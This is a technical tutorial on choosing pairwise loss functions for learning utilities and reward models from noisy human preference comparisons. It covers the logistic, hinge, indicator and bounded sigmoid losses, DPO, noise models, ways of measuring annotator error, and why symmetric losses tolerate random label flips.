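# Choosing a Pairwise Loss Function for Learning from Noisy Preferences

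## Comparisons, utilities and what a loss function does with them

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers how good things are from judgments about which of two things is better. Each comparison, or preference pair, consists of two options and a label marking the one somebody preferred. For example, a teacher might pick the stronger of two essays, or a reader might pick the chatbot answer they liked more. The usual aim is to learn a utility function, which assigns each option a single number, with higher numbers for better options. The function can then score options that nobody has compared. Most recent work concerns language models, where the options are responses to the same prompt and the utility is called the reward.

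The utility difference, z, for a comparison is the model's utility for the chosen option minus its utility for the rejected one. A positive z means the model ranks the two options as the label does, and a negative z means it ranks them the other way. A pairwise loss is a function that turns z into a penalty. Training searches for the utility function with the lowest average penalty over the comparisons in the dataset. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The risk is the same average taken over every comparison that one could collect.

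The search goes in small steps. At each step the software computes the gradient, which lists how fast the average loss would rise if each adjustable number in the model went up. It then changes every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a teacher prefers essay A to essay B, but the model gives A a utility of 0.2 and B a utility of 0.7. Then z = 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), is 0.974. Its slope at this point is −0.62, so raising z lowers the loss. Since z rises when A's utility goes up and when B's goes down, a step of size 0.5, taken directly on the two utilities, raises A to 0.51 and lowers B to 0.39. Now z = 0.12, the model ranks the essays as the teacher did, and the loss has fallen to 0.634.

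In a real model, the utilities of all options depend on the same parameters, so a step that fits one comparison better also changes the utilities in the others. The size of the loss's slope at z therefore acts as a weight that determines how much each comparison influences the step relative to the rest.

### Six losses

The table gives the six basic losses, with natural logarithms throughout.

| Loss | Formula | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 |
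|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator (0-1) | 1 if z ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 2.127 | 0.693 | 0.127 |
| Bounded sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 7.389 | 1 | 0.135 |

- Under the indicator loss a comparison costs 1 if the model contradicts it or produces a tie, and nothing if the model agrees, by however small a difference.
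- The logistic loss keeps falling as z grows, though ever more slowly, and on the wrong side of zero it climbs almost in a straight line.
- The bounded sigmoid loss smooths out the indicator's step: contradictions cost more than agreements, but no contradiction costs more than 1.
- The hinge loss is zero once z reaches 1 and rises in a straight line below that.
- The squared loss is lowest at a difference of exactly 1 and penalises overshooting as much as undershooting, which is why a correct z of 2 costs as much as a tie.
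- The exponential loss behaves much like the logistic loss for comparisons the model already satisfies, but it explodes for contradicted ones: a single label at z = −6 costs as much as 403 ties.

(Conventions for ties vary. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, set the indicator loss to 0.5 at z = 0. The choice matters only when two utilities are exactly equal.)

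The indicator loss comes closest to what most people mean by getting a comparison right or wrong, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient steps have no direction to follow. One purpose of the other five losses is to avoid this problem.

### Only differences count

Every loss in the table depends only on z. Utilities of 3 and 1 give z = 2, and so do utilities of 103 and 101, so adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change any loss or gradient. If the dataset only compares responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts. A user then can't tell which of two answers to different questions is better from their utilities, even if one is 5 and the other is 3.

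This blindness can help when scores contain a disturbance that depends only on the prompt, as when a lenient marker raises the score of every answer to one exam question. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies data of this kind. Subtracting two scores for the same prompt removes the disturbance exactly, whereas it may cause errors in a model fitted to the raw scores. For linear models, however, Lee and colleagues prove that using differences can also make the estimates more variable, so neither approach is always better.

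Doubling all the utilities, however, turns z = 2 into z = 4 and cuts the logistic loss from 0.127 to 0.018, although the ranking stays the same. The indicator loss does not change, since it depends only on the order. Whether the scale matters afterwards depends on how one uses the utilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that the correct order is enough for picking the best of several candidate responses.

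### Reward models and DPO

Developers of language models use pairwise losses in two main ways. In the older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, which reads a prompt with a response and returns a utility. In the usual construction, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they take an existing language model and attach a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number. They run the chosen and the rejected response through this model, subtract the rejected response's number from the chosen one's, and apply the logistic loss to the difference. Most go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. The logistic loss is the default because it follows from the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the probability that people choose A over B is an S-shaped function of the difference in utility.

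In the second stage of RLHF, the developers train the language model to give responses that earn high rewards. They subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this stage. A number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the second-stage problem has an exact solution. Write q(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to a response y, and p(y) for the probability under the best possible adjusted model. Then

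p(y) = q(y) · e^(utility(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the utility gives

utility(y) = β · log(p(y)/q(y)) + β · log Z.

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopelessly expensive. But β · log Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it is one of those constants that cancel in the difference:

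z = β · [log(p(chosen)/q(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/q(rejected))].

DPO puts this z into the logistic loss and trains the language model directly on that loss, where p now denotes the probabilities of the model being trained. The implicit utility is β times the log ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's.

The loss depends on the difference between the two implicit utilities, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Take β = 0.1, and suppose training has raised the log probability of the chosen response from −50 to −45 and lowered that of the rejected response from −48 to −63. The implicit utilities are 0.5 and −1.5, so z = 2 and the loss is 0.127. If the chosen response had instead fallen from −50 to −60 and the rejected one from −48 to −78, the utilities would be −1 and −3. Both z and the loss would be the same, although the model would have become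 less likely to write either response. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a tool in the open-source TRL library, notes that DPO typically widens the gap by suppressing rejected responses rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

The derivation of z does not depend on the logistic loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces that loss with other functions and recovers existing methods. The hinge loss gives the core of SLiC, and the squared loss gives IPO.

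Pairwise losses are also used outside language modelling. *Pointwise or Pairwise* mentions essay scoring and speech quality assessment, where researchers sometimes build pairs even though they have numerical scores. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards from images, uses the logistic loss so that it can learn from different kinds of evidence, including records of success and failure and the order of frames in a demonstration.

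### Two losses called "sigmoid"

Two different losses are called "sigmoid loss". Both contain the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use the name for the bounded loss 1/(1 + e^z), which equals σ(−z). In Hugging Face's trainer, the default option "sigmoid" is the logistic loss, −log σ(z), as is the option of the same name in the code library of the chip maker Cerebras. Somebody who reads in a paper that the sigmoid loss withstands wrong labels, and then sets the option "sigmoid", therefore gets the logistic loss instead of the bounded one.

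The mix-up matters because the slopes of the two losses change in opposite ways as a label is more badly contradicted. For the logistic loss, the size of the slope is σ(−z), which approaches 1 as the contradiction gets worse. For the bounded sigmoid loss, it is σ(z) · σ(−z), which peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and shrinks towards zero on both sides. At z = −2, the sizes are 0.88 and 0.10. At z = −6, they are 0.998 and 0.0025, so the slope is about 400 times as large under the logistic loss.

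Which behaviour is better depends on whether the label or the model is wrong. If the label is right and the model badly wrong, the logistic loss corrects the model quickly, while the bounded loss barely changes it. If the label is wrong, the logistic loss pushes the model hardest where it was most clearly right. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, consider DPO's weighting risky for this reason and propose a weight that shrinks once the model strongly contradicts the label. Rafailov and colleagues had defended DPO's weighting because the language model could degenerate when they removed it and every comparison pulled equally hard. But they tested a growing weight against a constant one, so their result doesn't show how a shrinking weight would perform.

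### Comparisons as a classification problem

Fitting utilities to comparisons is a classification task, like sorting e-mail into spam and non-spam. For two options a and b in a fixed order, the label is +1 if somebody preferred a and −1 if they preferred b. The model's score is utility(a) − utility(b), and the sign of the score is its prediction. The label times the score equals z, the utility of the preferred option minus the utility of the other.

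Swapping the two options flips the label between +1 and −1. It also changes the sign of the score, because the score is the difference between the two utilities. Their product stays the same, and so does the loss, so the order in which a file stores the options has no effect. A classifier that reads both options together doesn't guarantee this and might favour whichever comes first.

When the utility is a weighted sum of measurable features, minimising the logistic loss is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. Classification accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the chosen option has the higher utility, is 1 minus the average indicator loss. Hugging Face's trainer reports this accuracy during training, though it minimises the logistic loss by default.

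If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can satisfy all three comparisons, because the three utility differences add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. Tang and colleagues recommend scoring the two options in each comparison jointly in such cases.

The classification view also makes it easy to see how each loss handles contradictory labels. Suppose ten readers compare the same two answers, and seven choose A while three choose B. If z is the utility of A minus that of B, the average loss is 0.7 · loss(z) + 0.3 · loss(−z). For the logistic loss, this average is smallest at z = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and σ(0.85) = 0.7, so we can recover the readers' split from the utilities. The squared loss also preserves the split, with its minimum at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The hinge loss has its minimum at 1, as it would for a majority of six or nine. Under the indicator loss every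 positive z is equally good, and under the bounded sigmoid loss the average keeps falling as z grows and has no minimum. All five losses put A above B but handle the three dissenting votes differently, which is why *Differential Voting* (2026) treats the choice of a loss as the choice of a voting rule. We cannot tell from the ten labels whether the three readers made a mistake or really did prefer B.

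## Finding out what kind of noise the comparisons contain

The three readers who chose B may have clicked carelessly, found it hard to tell which answer was better, or wanted something different from an answer than the other seven did. The reason matters because it affects how they will label other pairs. Careless readers will also mislabel pairs in which one answer is far better, while readers who only had trouble because the answers were close in quality will label those pairs correctly.

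Let d be the true utility of option A minus that of option B. Unlike z, d does not depend on the model or the label. A noise model gives the probability P(A) that a label favours A for a given d.

### Errors on close calls

In a random utility model, people perceive each option's utility with a random disturbance and pick whichever option looks better at that moment. If the disturbances follow a Gaussian bell curve with standard deviation s, then

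P(A) = Φ(d / (√2 · s)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale 1, then P(A) = σ(d), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Both versions make the choice a coin toss at d = 0 and almost certain when d is large.

Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, simulate a person, Alice, who compares 19 pairs of home temperatures. With a little noise, she makes two mistakes, picking 15 degrees over 19 and 21 over 19, and in both pairs she likes the two temperatures almost equally. The tutorial also shows that it matters whether a disturbance affects a single comparison or an option itself. If a draught makes 19 degrees feel worse than usual, every comparison involving 19 degrees shifts together. In a simulation with 80 comparisons, a model that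 treated the errors as independent fitted such disturbances as part of Alice's taste, and its estimates were overconfident.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a sharper version in 1956. In his model, a person prefers A only if d exceeds a threshold δ, the just noticeable difference, and sees no difference if d lies between −δ and δ. This indifference isn't transitive. With δ = 0.025 and utilities of 0, 0.02 and 0.04, Alice can't tell the first option from the second or the second from the third, but she can tell the first from the third. If she has to choose and guesses when she sees no difference, P(A) is 1/2 inside the threshold and jumps to 1 above it. In the tutorial's example, a threshold of 0.025 makes Alice indifferent on exactly the two pairs she got wrong under random noise, so an "about the same" button would have kept those two errors out of the data.

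### Errors that remain when the difference is huge

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human error does not fall to zero as the difference becomes extreme. This gives

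P(A) = 0.9 · σ(d) + 0.05,

which never exceeds 95%. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

For a general flip rate ε, the formula is

P(A) = (1 − ε) · σ(d) + ε · σ(−d).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build on this model. They treat ε as known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying values on held-out data. Even a small ε matters a lot when d is large. At d = 6, about one label in 400 is wrong under the plain logistic model, compared with one in 19 when a 5% flip rate is added. Simulated teachers can combine the two kinds of error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, has one setting for noise on close calls and another for flips at a constant rate.

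*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed rate is unrealistic because annotators are more likely to make mistakes on some pairs than on others. It keeps the formula but lets ε vary by pair, predicting it from the lengths of the responses, how improbable they are under the language model, and the gap between their rewards. A long, convoluted pair can therefore have a high flip rate even if one response is clearly better. The reward gap is an awkward predictor because σ(d) already makes errors more common when the gap is small, so ε and σ(d) can account for the same mistakes.

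### One-sided errors and disagreement

Suppose annotators compare answers from two language models, M and N, and M's answer is truly better in 60% of pairs. Because the annotators like M's style, they wrongly pick M in 30% of the pairs that N should win, but they never wrongly pick N. Then 12% of the labels are wrong and M wins 72% of the recorded comparisons. With a constant flip rate of 12%, M would win only 57.6%. The same share of wrong labels can therefore inflate or shrink M's lead, depending on whether the errors all favor M or are spread evenly across the pairs.

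We can model such a bias as a bonus b for the favoured option, so that P(A) = σ(d + b) if A comes from M and B from N. A utility function that can recognise M's style will learn the bonus as part of the utility, and more labels from the same annotators won't remove it.

A preference for the left or right side of the screen does less harm. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that separate error rates for the two positions have the same effect on the risk as a single, averaged flip rate. If the better answer is equally often on either side, and annotators mislabel 20% of the pairs where it is on the right but none where it is on the left, the effect is the same as a flip rate of 10%. This holds only if position is unrelated to content, so it fails if M's answers always appear on the left.

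Disagreement between people can produce the same mixed labels without anybody making a mistake. If group k makes up a share w_k of the annotators and sees a utility difference d_k, then

P(A) = w_1 · σ(d_1) + w_2 · σ(d_2) + …

Suppose d = 3 for the 80% of annotators who want short answers, and d = −3 for the 20% who want detail. A then wins 77% of the time, compared with 95% if all of them wanted short answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in language processing that traces such splits to ambiguous wording and differing values. One person's preferences can also change with the situation, as when someone wants one temperature for exercising and another for relaxing.

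The table shows how often a label favours A under each model.

| Noise model | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, s = 1 | 50% | 76.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Gumbel noise (logistic) | 50% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| Threshold δ = 2, guessing below it | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic with 5% flips | 50% | 70.8% | 90.7% | 94.8% |
| Logistic with bonus b = 1 for A | 73.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
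| 80% of people see d, 20% see −d | 50% | 63.9% | 77.2% | 79.9% |

### Asking the same person twice

If an annotator's preference stays the same and each label flips independently with probability ε, two of their labels for the same pair agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². So you can estimate ε from the agreement rate.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. Agreement was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, which gives flip rates of about 15% and 29%. Errors on close calls would produce this pattern, but with only 46 and 29 pairs, the gap could easily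 be chance. The flip rates are probably also somewhat too high, because a second judgment of "about the same" would count as a change of mind.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same problem in two existing datasets of scores from individual annotators. In PRISM, 19.9% of near-identical items received scores from the same annotator that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The figure for PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, is 35.7%, but it overstates the noise because four of the seven prompt pairs used to calculate it differed in ways that should have changed the score. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. These figures are not flip rates for comparisons,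 since a person can change both scores and still rank the options the same way.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators also rated content about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, so their errors would not cancel out in a larger sample.

### Asking several people

Two annotators with the same preferences and the same flip rate ε also agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². But annotators can disagree because their tastes differ, so a flip rate calculated from disagreement between them is better read as an upper estimate of individual error.

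Agreement varies a lot between datasets. *TaP* (2025) reports almost 80% agreement between human annotators, and gives 60–75% for comparison. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the original researchers agreed with their annotators 63% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants judge pairs from HH-RLHF, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If all the disagreement were error, agreement rates of 80%, 63% and 56.1% would mean flip rates of roughly 11%, 25% and 33%.

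Separating error from taste requires measuring both each annotator's consistency and the agreement between annotators on the same material. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports both, though for ratings of how similar two responses are. Annotators who saw a pair again in reverse order never changed their rating by more than one point on a five-point scale. Yet agreement between annotators about similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Because annotators were fairly consistent individually but disagreed with one another, a repeat test alone would have suggested that the data contained little noise.

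Annotators often disagree even when they have strong preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators scored the responses in each of 12,000 pairs. Annotators favoured different responses in 24% of the pairs, excluding those where everyone was neutral or had only a slight preference.

In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. They could be more accurate than humans, or they could share a bias, so agreement between models needs more careful interpretation.

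### Planting comparisons with known answers

A practitioner can mix in pairs with an indisputable answer, such as a good response against the same response with its second half missing. Since d is very large for these pairs, errors on them measure the constant flip rate almost directly. The estimate requires a fair number of pairs, because 10 errors in 200 suggest a rate of 5% but are compatible with anything from about 3% to 9%. The pairs should look like ordinary ones, or annotators will take extra care over them. Pairs of identical responses test for position bias, because without it people should choose the left-hand response half the time.

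Asking annotators to justify their choices is a poor way to check their labels. In Wu's study, the page where participants explained their choice sometimes showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of 200 such swaps, and many defended the response they had rejected. Annotators are therefore unlikely to notice if software reverses a label.

### Plotting errors against the size of the difference

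With an independent estimate of d, such as the average score from several other people, one can plot the error rate against the size of the difference and compare it with the rows of the table. The error rate falls toward zero as d grows if the errors come from close calls, but levels off above zero if choices are flipped at a constant rate. A one-sided bias makes the choices split unevenly at d = 0.

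The independent estimate has to measure what people care about. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human labels with the built-in reward of a simulated task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradict the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. Random error can't explain a rate clearly above 50%, because people who guessed on every pair would be wrong only half the time. The paper treats the disagreement as exceptionally heavy noise, but more likely people were judging something that the reward leaves out. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) found a case of this in a simpler task, where people's choices between clips depended on how good the decisions were as well as on the reward collected during the clip. For example, a car that scrapes a wall while escaping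 a crash may earn less in those few seconds than a car speeding towards the wall, but most people would prefer the first clip.

Automatic estimates have a similar weakness. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns low probability, on five datasets. It flagged 47.8% of SHP, 39.0% of HH-RLHF, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. These figures are a useful warning about SHP and HH-RLHF, but they should not be used as flip rates in a loss. A classifier also assigns low probability to correct labels that are hard to predict, and Pan and colleagues model responses individually rather than in pairs, so a mediocre response that beat a worse one can look mislabelled.

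Where the errors fall matters, as well as how many there are. In the simulations of *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the method detected nearly all flips that were clear-cut enough, but no method could undo flips on close pairs. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, either on the closest pairs or on the clearest ones. Reversing the closest pairs changed a small reward model's preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% for the clearest. Reversing the closest pairs is harsher than ordinary confusion, though, because people who guess on a close pair still get it right half the time.

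### Datasets with one label per pair

You can't make most of these measurements on a dataset someone else collected. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. If each pair has only one label and the file doesn't identify the annotators, you can't tell several kinds of noise apart.

Suppose that, across many similar pairs, the labels favour A 70% of the time. This fits d = 0.85 with no flips, d = 1.61 with a flip rate of 20%, or an enormous d with a flip rate of 30%. Disagreement between people can also produce the same data as flips. If 20% of people have exactly the opposite utilities to everyone else, P(A) = 0.8 · σ(d) + 0.2 · σ(−d), which is the formula for a flip rate of 20%. The two cases give identical data however many pairs one collects, although a fifth of the labels are mistakes with flips and none need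 be with disagreement. Similarly, the data can't distinguish a bonus for model M's answers from M's answers being better.

Options that appear in several pairs can partly reveal whether some labels are flipped at random. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the logistic model without flips predicts that A beats C 94.1% of the time. With a 5% flip rate, it predicts 91.5%. Distinguishing these two rates takes several hundred comparisons of A with C, and the conclusion is reliable only if the logistic curve is correct. This check is impossible when every response appears in just one pair, as is common with language models.

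Annotator identifiers help more, and keeping them takes no extra effort. If each person labelled many pairs, you can check whether some people consistently favour long answers or one model's style, even if nobody labelled the same pair twice. Separating a person's mistakes from their preferences still requires repeated labels, but repeating a few hundred pairs is enough to get a rough estimate of the flip rate, which the flip-corrected losses discussed later need.

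## The indicator loss: counting contradicted comparisons

The indicator loss requires no estimate of the flip rate. Its average is the share of labels that the utilities contradict, so the best utility function is the one that contradicts the fewest. Cohen, Schapire and Singer (2011), in *Learning to Order Things*, used this measure to combine the rankings of several search engines. Their feedback consisted of judgments that one page should rank above another. They allowed these judgments to conflict, since one can count contradicted labels however inconsistent the labels are.

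Suppose A beats B in 6 of 10 comparisons and C beats D in 10 of 10. Any utility function that puts A above B and C above D contradicts 4 of the 20 labels, for an average loss of 0.2, which is the lowest possible. The loss is the same whether A is ahead of B by 0.001 or by 1,000, and likewise for C and D. Minimizing it therefore gives us only two orderings, not how large either preference is or how sure we should be of it. Yet the evidence for C over D is much stronger than the evidence for A over B. If people chose at random, at least 6 of 10 labels would favour A 38% of the time, while all 10 would favour C about once in a thousand times.

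The number of votes does matter when a model can't satisfy both orderings. Suppose the utility depends only on length, and A and D are the longer answers in their pairs. Preferring long answers contradicts 4 + 10 = 14 labels, while preferring short ones contradicts 6. The loss is therefore lower when the model prefers short answers, even though this ranks B above A.

When people say that the indicator loss ignores noise, they can mean three different things:

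- It contains no model of how errors arise.
- It charges the same for contradicting a near tie as for contradicting an obvious case.
- Random flips at a uniform rate do not change which utility function is best.

The missing error model and the flat charge throw information away, whereas the insensitivity to flips is the main reason to want this loss.

### No model of error

The indicator loss has no formula that turns utility differences into probabilities, so utilities fitted with it don't tell you how likely the next person is to choose A. To get probabilities one has to add an assumption, and the strictest one is that labels are never wrong. Benavoli and Azzimonti write this down as the indicator likelihood:

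P(labels | utilities) = 1 if the utilities agree with every label, and 0 otherwise.

Their indicator is 1 for agreement, whereas the loss is 1 for contradiction. They start from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible utility functions. The likelihood eliminates every function that contradicts at least one label. The posterior consists of the remaining functions, with their probabilities scaled up to add to one.

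With 19 error-free comparisons from Alice, Benavoli and Azzimonti's simulated person, the posterior left open whether she preferred 20 degrees to 18, which appeared in none of the pairs. With 40 comparisons, the probability that she preferred 20 degrees was close to 1. The model's uncertainty therefore comes only from comparisons nobody has made, never from doubt about a label. The labels also can't determine the scale of the utilities, because only the order matters, so the prior fixes it.

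If we add one contradictory pair, with A preferred to B in one label and B preferred to A in another, every utility function contradicts one of the two labels. The whole dataset then has probability zero, however many consistent comparisons it also contains. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the data, so the posterior is undefined. Allowing ties doesn't help, because equal utilities would satisfy both labels but an exact tie has probability zero under the Gaussian prior. The six-to-four split between A and B therefore leaves the indicator likelihood without a defined posterior, while the indicator loss is only 0.2. If we convert the likelihood into a loss by taking its negative logarithm, the loss for a contradiction is infinity instead of 1.

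The usual fix is to replace the step with the smooth curve Φ(z/s), where s sets the amount of noise, so that the posterior exists for any dataset. A label has a 16% chance of contradicting a utility difference of 0.05 when s = 0.05, and about a 3 in 10 million chance when s = 0.01. Benavoli and Azzimonti prove that for consistent preferences the smooth likelihood converges to the indicator likelihood as s shrinks to zero, so using it sacrifices little even when one trusts every label.

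### The same charge for every contradiction

The indicator loss adds 1 for every contradicted comparison, but when errors come from close calls, some contradictions are stronger evidence of a wrong prediction than others. Under the logistic noise model, if two items' scores differ by d, a correct label is e^d times as likely as a wrong one. At d = 0.1 the odds are only 1.1 to 1, so a label against the true order is hardly surprising. At d = 6 they are 403 to 1, so a label that contradicts a predicted difference that large is a strong sign that the prediction is wrong.

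A flat charge is exactly right if errors are equally likely on every pair. With flip rate ε, a utility function that contradicts m of n labels gives those labels the probability

ε^m · (1 − ε)^(n − m).

For any ε below one half, this is largest when m is smallest. *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) points out that the order with the fewest contradictions is therefore the maximum-likelihood order, the one under which the observed labels are most probable. We don't need to know ε to find it. So although the indicator loss contains no model of error, minimising it gives the same order as fitting a model with a constant flip rate.

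Because the indicator loss counts every contradicted comparison equally, it also limits the effect of a few extreme errors. Nguyen and Sanner (2013), in *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*, illustrate this with 300 points in two classes, of which 10% are outliers. The best straight line misclassifies 39 points. Lines fitted with the squared, logistic and hinge losses each misclassify at least 61, because these losses grow as a point lies further on the wrong side, so the outliers pull the line towards them. In preference data, an outlier corresponds to a wrong label on a pair whose utilities should be far apart.

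### Why random flips don't move the best solution

Call a loss symmetric if loss(z) + loss(−z) is the same constant K for every z. Take a comparison and let z be the utility difference measured against its correct label. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct and the comparison costs loss(z). With probability ε the label is flipped and the comparison costs loss(−z), which for a symmetric loss is K − loss(z). The expected cost is

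(1 − ε) · loss(z) + ε · (K − loss(z)) = (1 − 2ε) · loss(z) + εK.

Averaging over all comparisons gives

risk with flips = (1 − 2ε) · risk without flips + εK.

The term εK is the same for all utility functions, and 1 − 2ε is positive when ε is below 0.5. Flips therefore shrink the differences in risk between utility functions without changing their order, so the same function still has the lowest risk. At ε = 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above that the order reverses.

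For example, suppose one utility function contradicts 10% of the correct labels and a second contradicts 20%. With a flip rate of 20%, they contradict 0.6 · 10% + 20% = 26% and 0.6 · 20% + 20% = 32% of the recorded labels. With a flip rate of 40%, the figures are 42% and 44%. The first function still contradicts fewer labels, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six and then to two.

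Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014) proved this for ordinary classification in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* extends it to reward models. The second paper also proves that a reward with the right order is enough for the second stage of RLHF to improve on the reference model. It does not prove that the improvement will be as large as with the true utilities.

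The table shows loss(z) + loss(−z) for the six basic losses.

| Loss | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator (ties cost 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bounded sigmoid | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 1.386 | 2.254 | 4.036 |
| Hinge | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Squared | 2 | 10 | 34 |
| Exponential | 2 | 7.52 | 54.6 |

Only the indicator loss and the bounded sigmoid loss are symmetric, and the indicator loss is not symmetric at z = 0 if a tie counts as a loss of 1. For the logistic loss, loss(−z) − loss(z) = z, so the expected loss when labels flip with probability ε is loss(z) + εz. The flips therefore act like a penalty on large correct differences and change the best solution.

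### When some pairs attract more errors than others

If the flip rate ε varies from pair to pair, each comparison has its own factor 1 − 2ε, so pairs that are mislabeled more often count for less. This can change which utility function is best. Suppose half of all comparisons involve short answers, which annotators always label correctly, and half involve long answers, which they mislabel 40% of the time. Utility function U contradicts 10% of the correct labels for short answers and none for long ones. Utility function V contradicts none for short answers and 30% for long ones.

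| Function | Correct labels contradicted | Recorded labels contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| U | 5% | 25% |
| V | 15% | 23% |

V makes three times as many real errors as U but has the lower loss on the recorded labels, because its errors fall where the labels are least reliable.

Ghosh and colleagues give two conditions that rule this out for a symmetric loss. Every pair's flip rate has to be below one half, and some available utility function must have zero risk on the correct labels. That function has a loss of zero on every single comparison, so it remains the best however one weights them. If the lowest achievable risk is r instead of zero, and the highest flip rate is ε_max, then the function learned from noisy labels has a risk on correct labels of at most

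r / (1 − 2 · ε_max).

With a highest flip rate of 40%, this is five times r. In the example it allows up to 25%, and V has 15%.

Bradley-Terry noise meets these conditions if the model can represent the true order, so the indicator loss tolerates it too. If we define the correct label as the one that favours the option with the higher true utility, the true utility function contradicts no correct label. Every flip rate is also below one half, because even on a near tie people choose the better option slightly more often than not. If the model can't represent the true order, as when the utility can depend only on length, r is above zero and only the bound still applies.

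One-sided errors can violate the condition on flip rates. Suppose B is better than A by 0.5, but annotators give A's style a bonus of 1. The labels then favour A with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 62%, which is the flip rate on this pair, so minimising the indicator loss ranks A above B. When labels differ because people disagree, minimising the loss similarly favours the majority's choice on each pair, whether or not the minority made a mistake.

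### Flips still cost data

Ghosh and colleagues proved the result about flips for the risk. They stress that they have not proved it for the average over a finite dataset, though they consider it plausible when there are many examples and the model is not too flexible. Suppose A is better than B but each label has a 40% chance of being flipped. With 10 labels, the majority favours B 17% of the time, and the vote is tied another 20% of the time. With 100 labels, the majority favours B less than 2% of the time.

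The amount of data required grows quickly with the flip rate. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies how to infer the way a policy maker weighs different people's interests from their choices between pairs of policies. For the indicator loss with random flips at a rate of ε, the number of comparisons in the paper's guarantee is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)². This is about 1.6 times as many as with clean labels at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. The square arises because flips shrink the lead of the better function by the factor 1 − 2ε, and halving the random error in an average takes four times as much data. Pardeshi and colleagues correct the loss for a known flip rate, but this only shifts and rescales the indicator loss, so the best solution stays the same.

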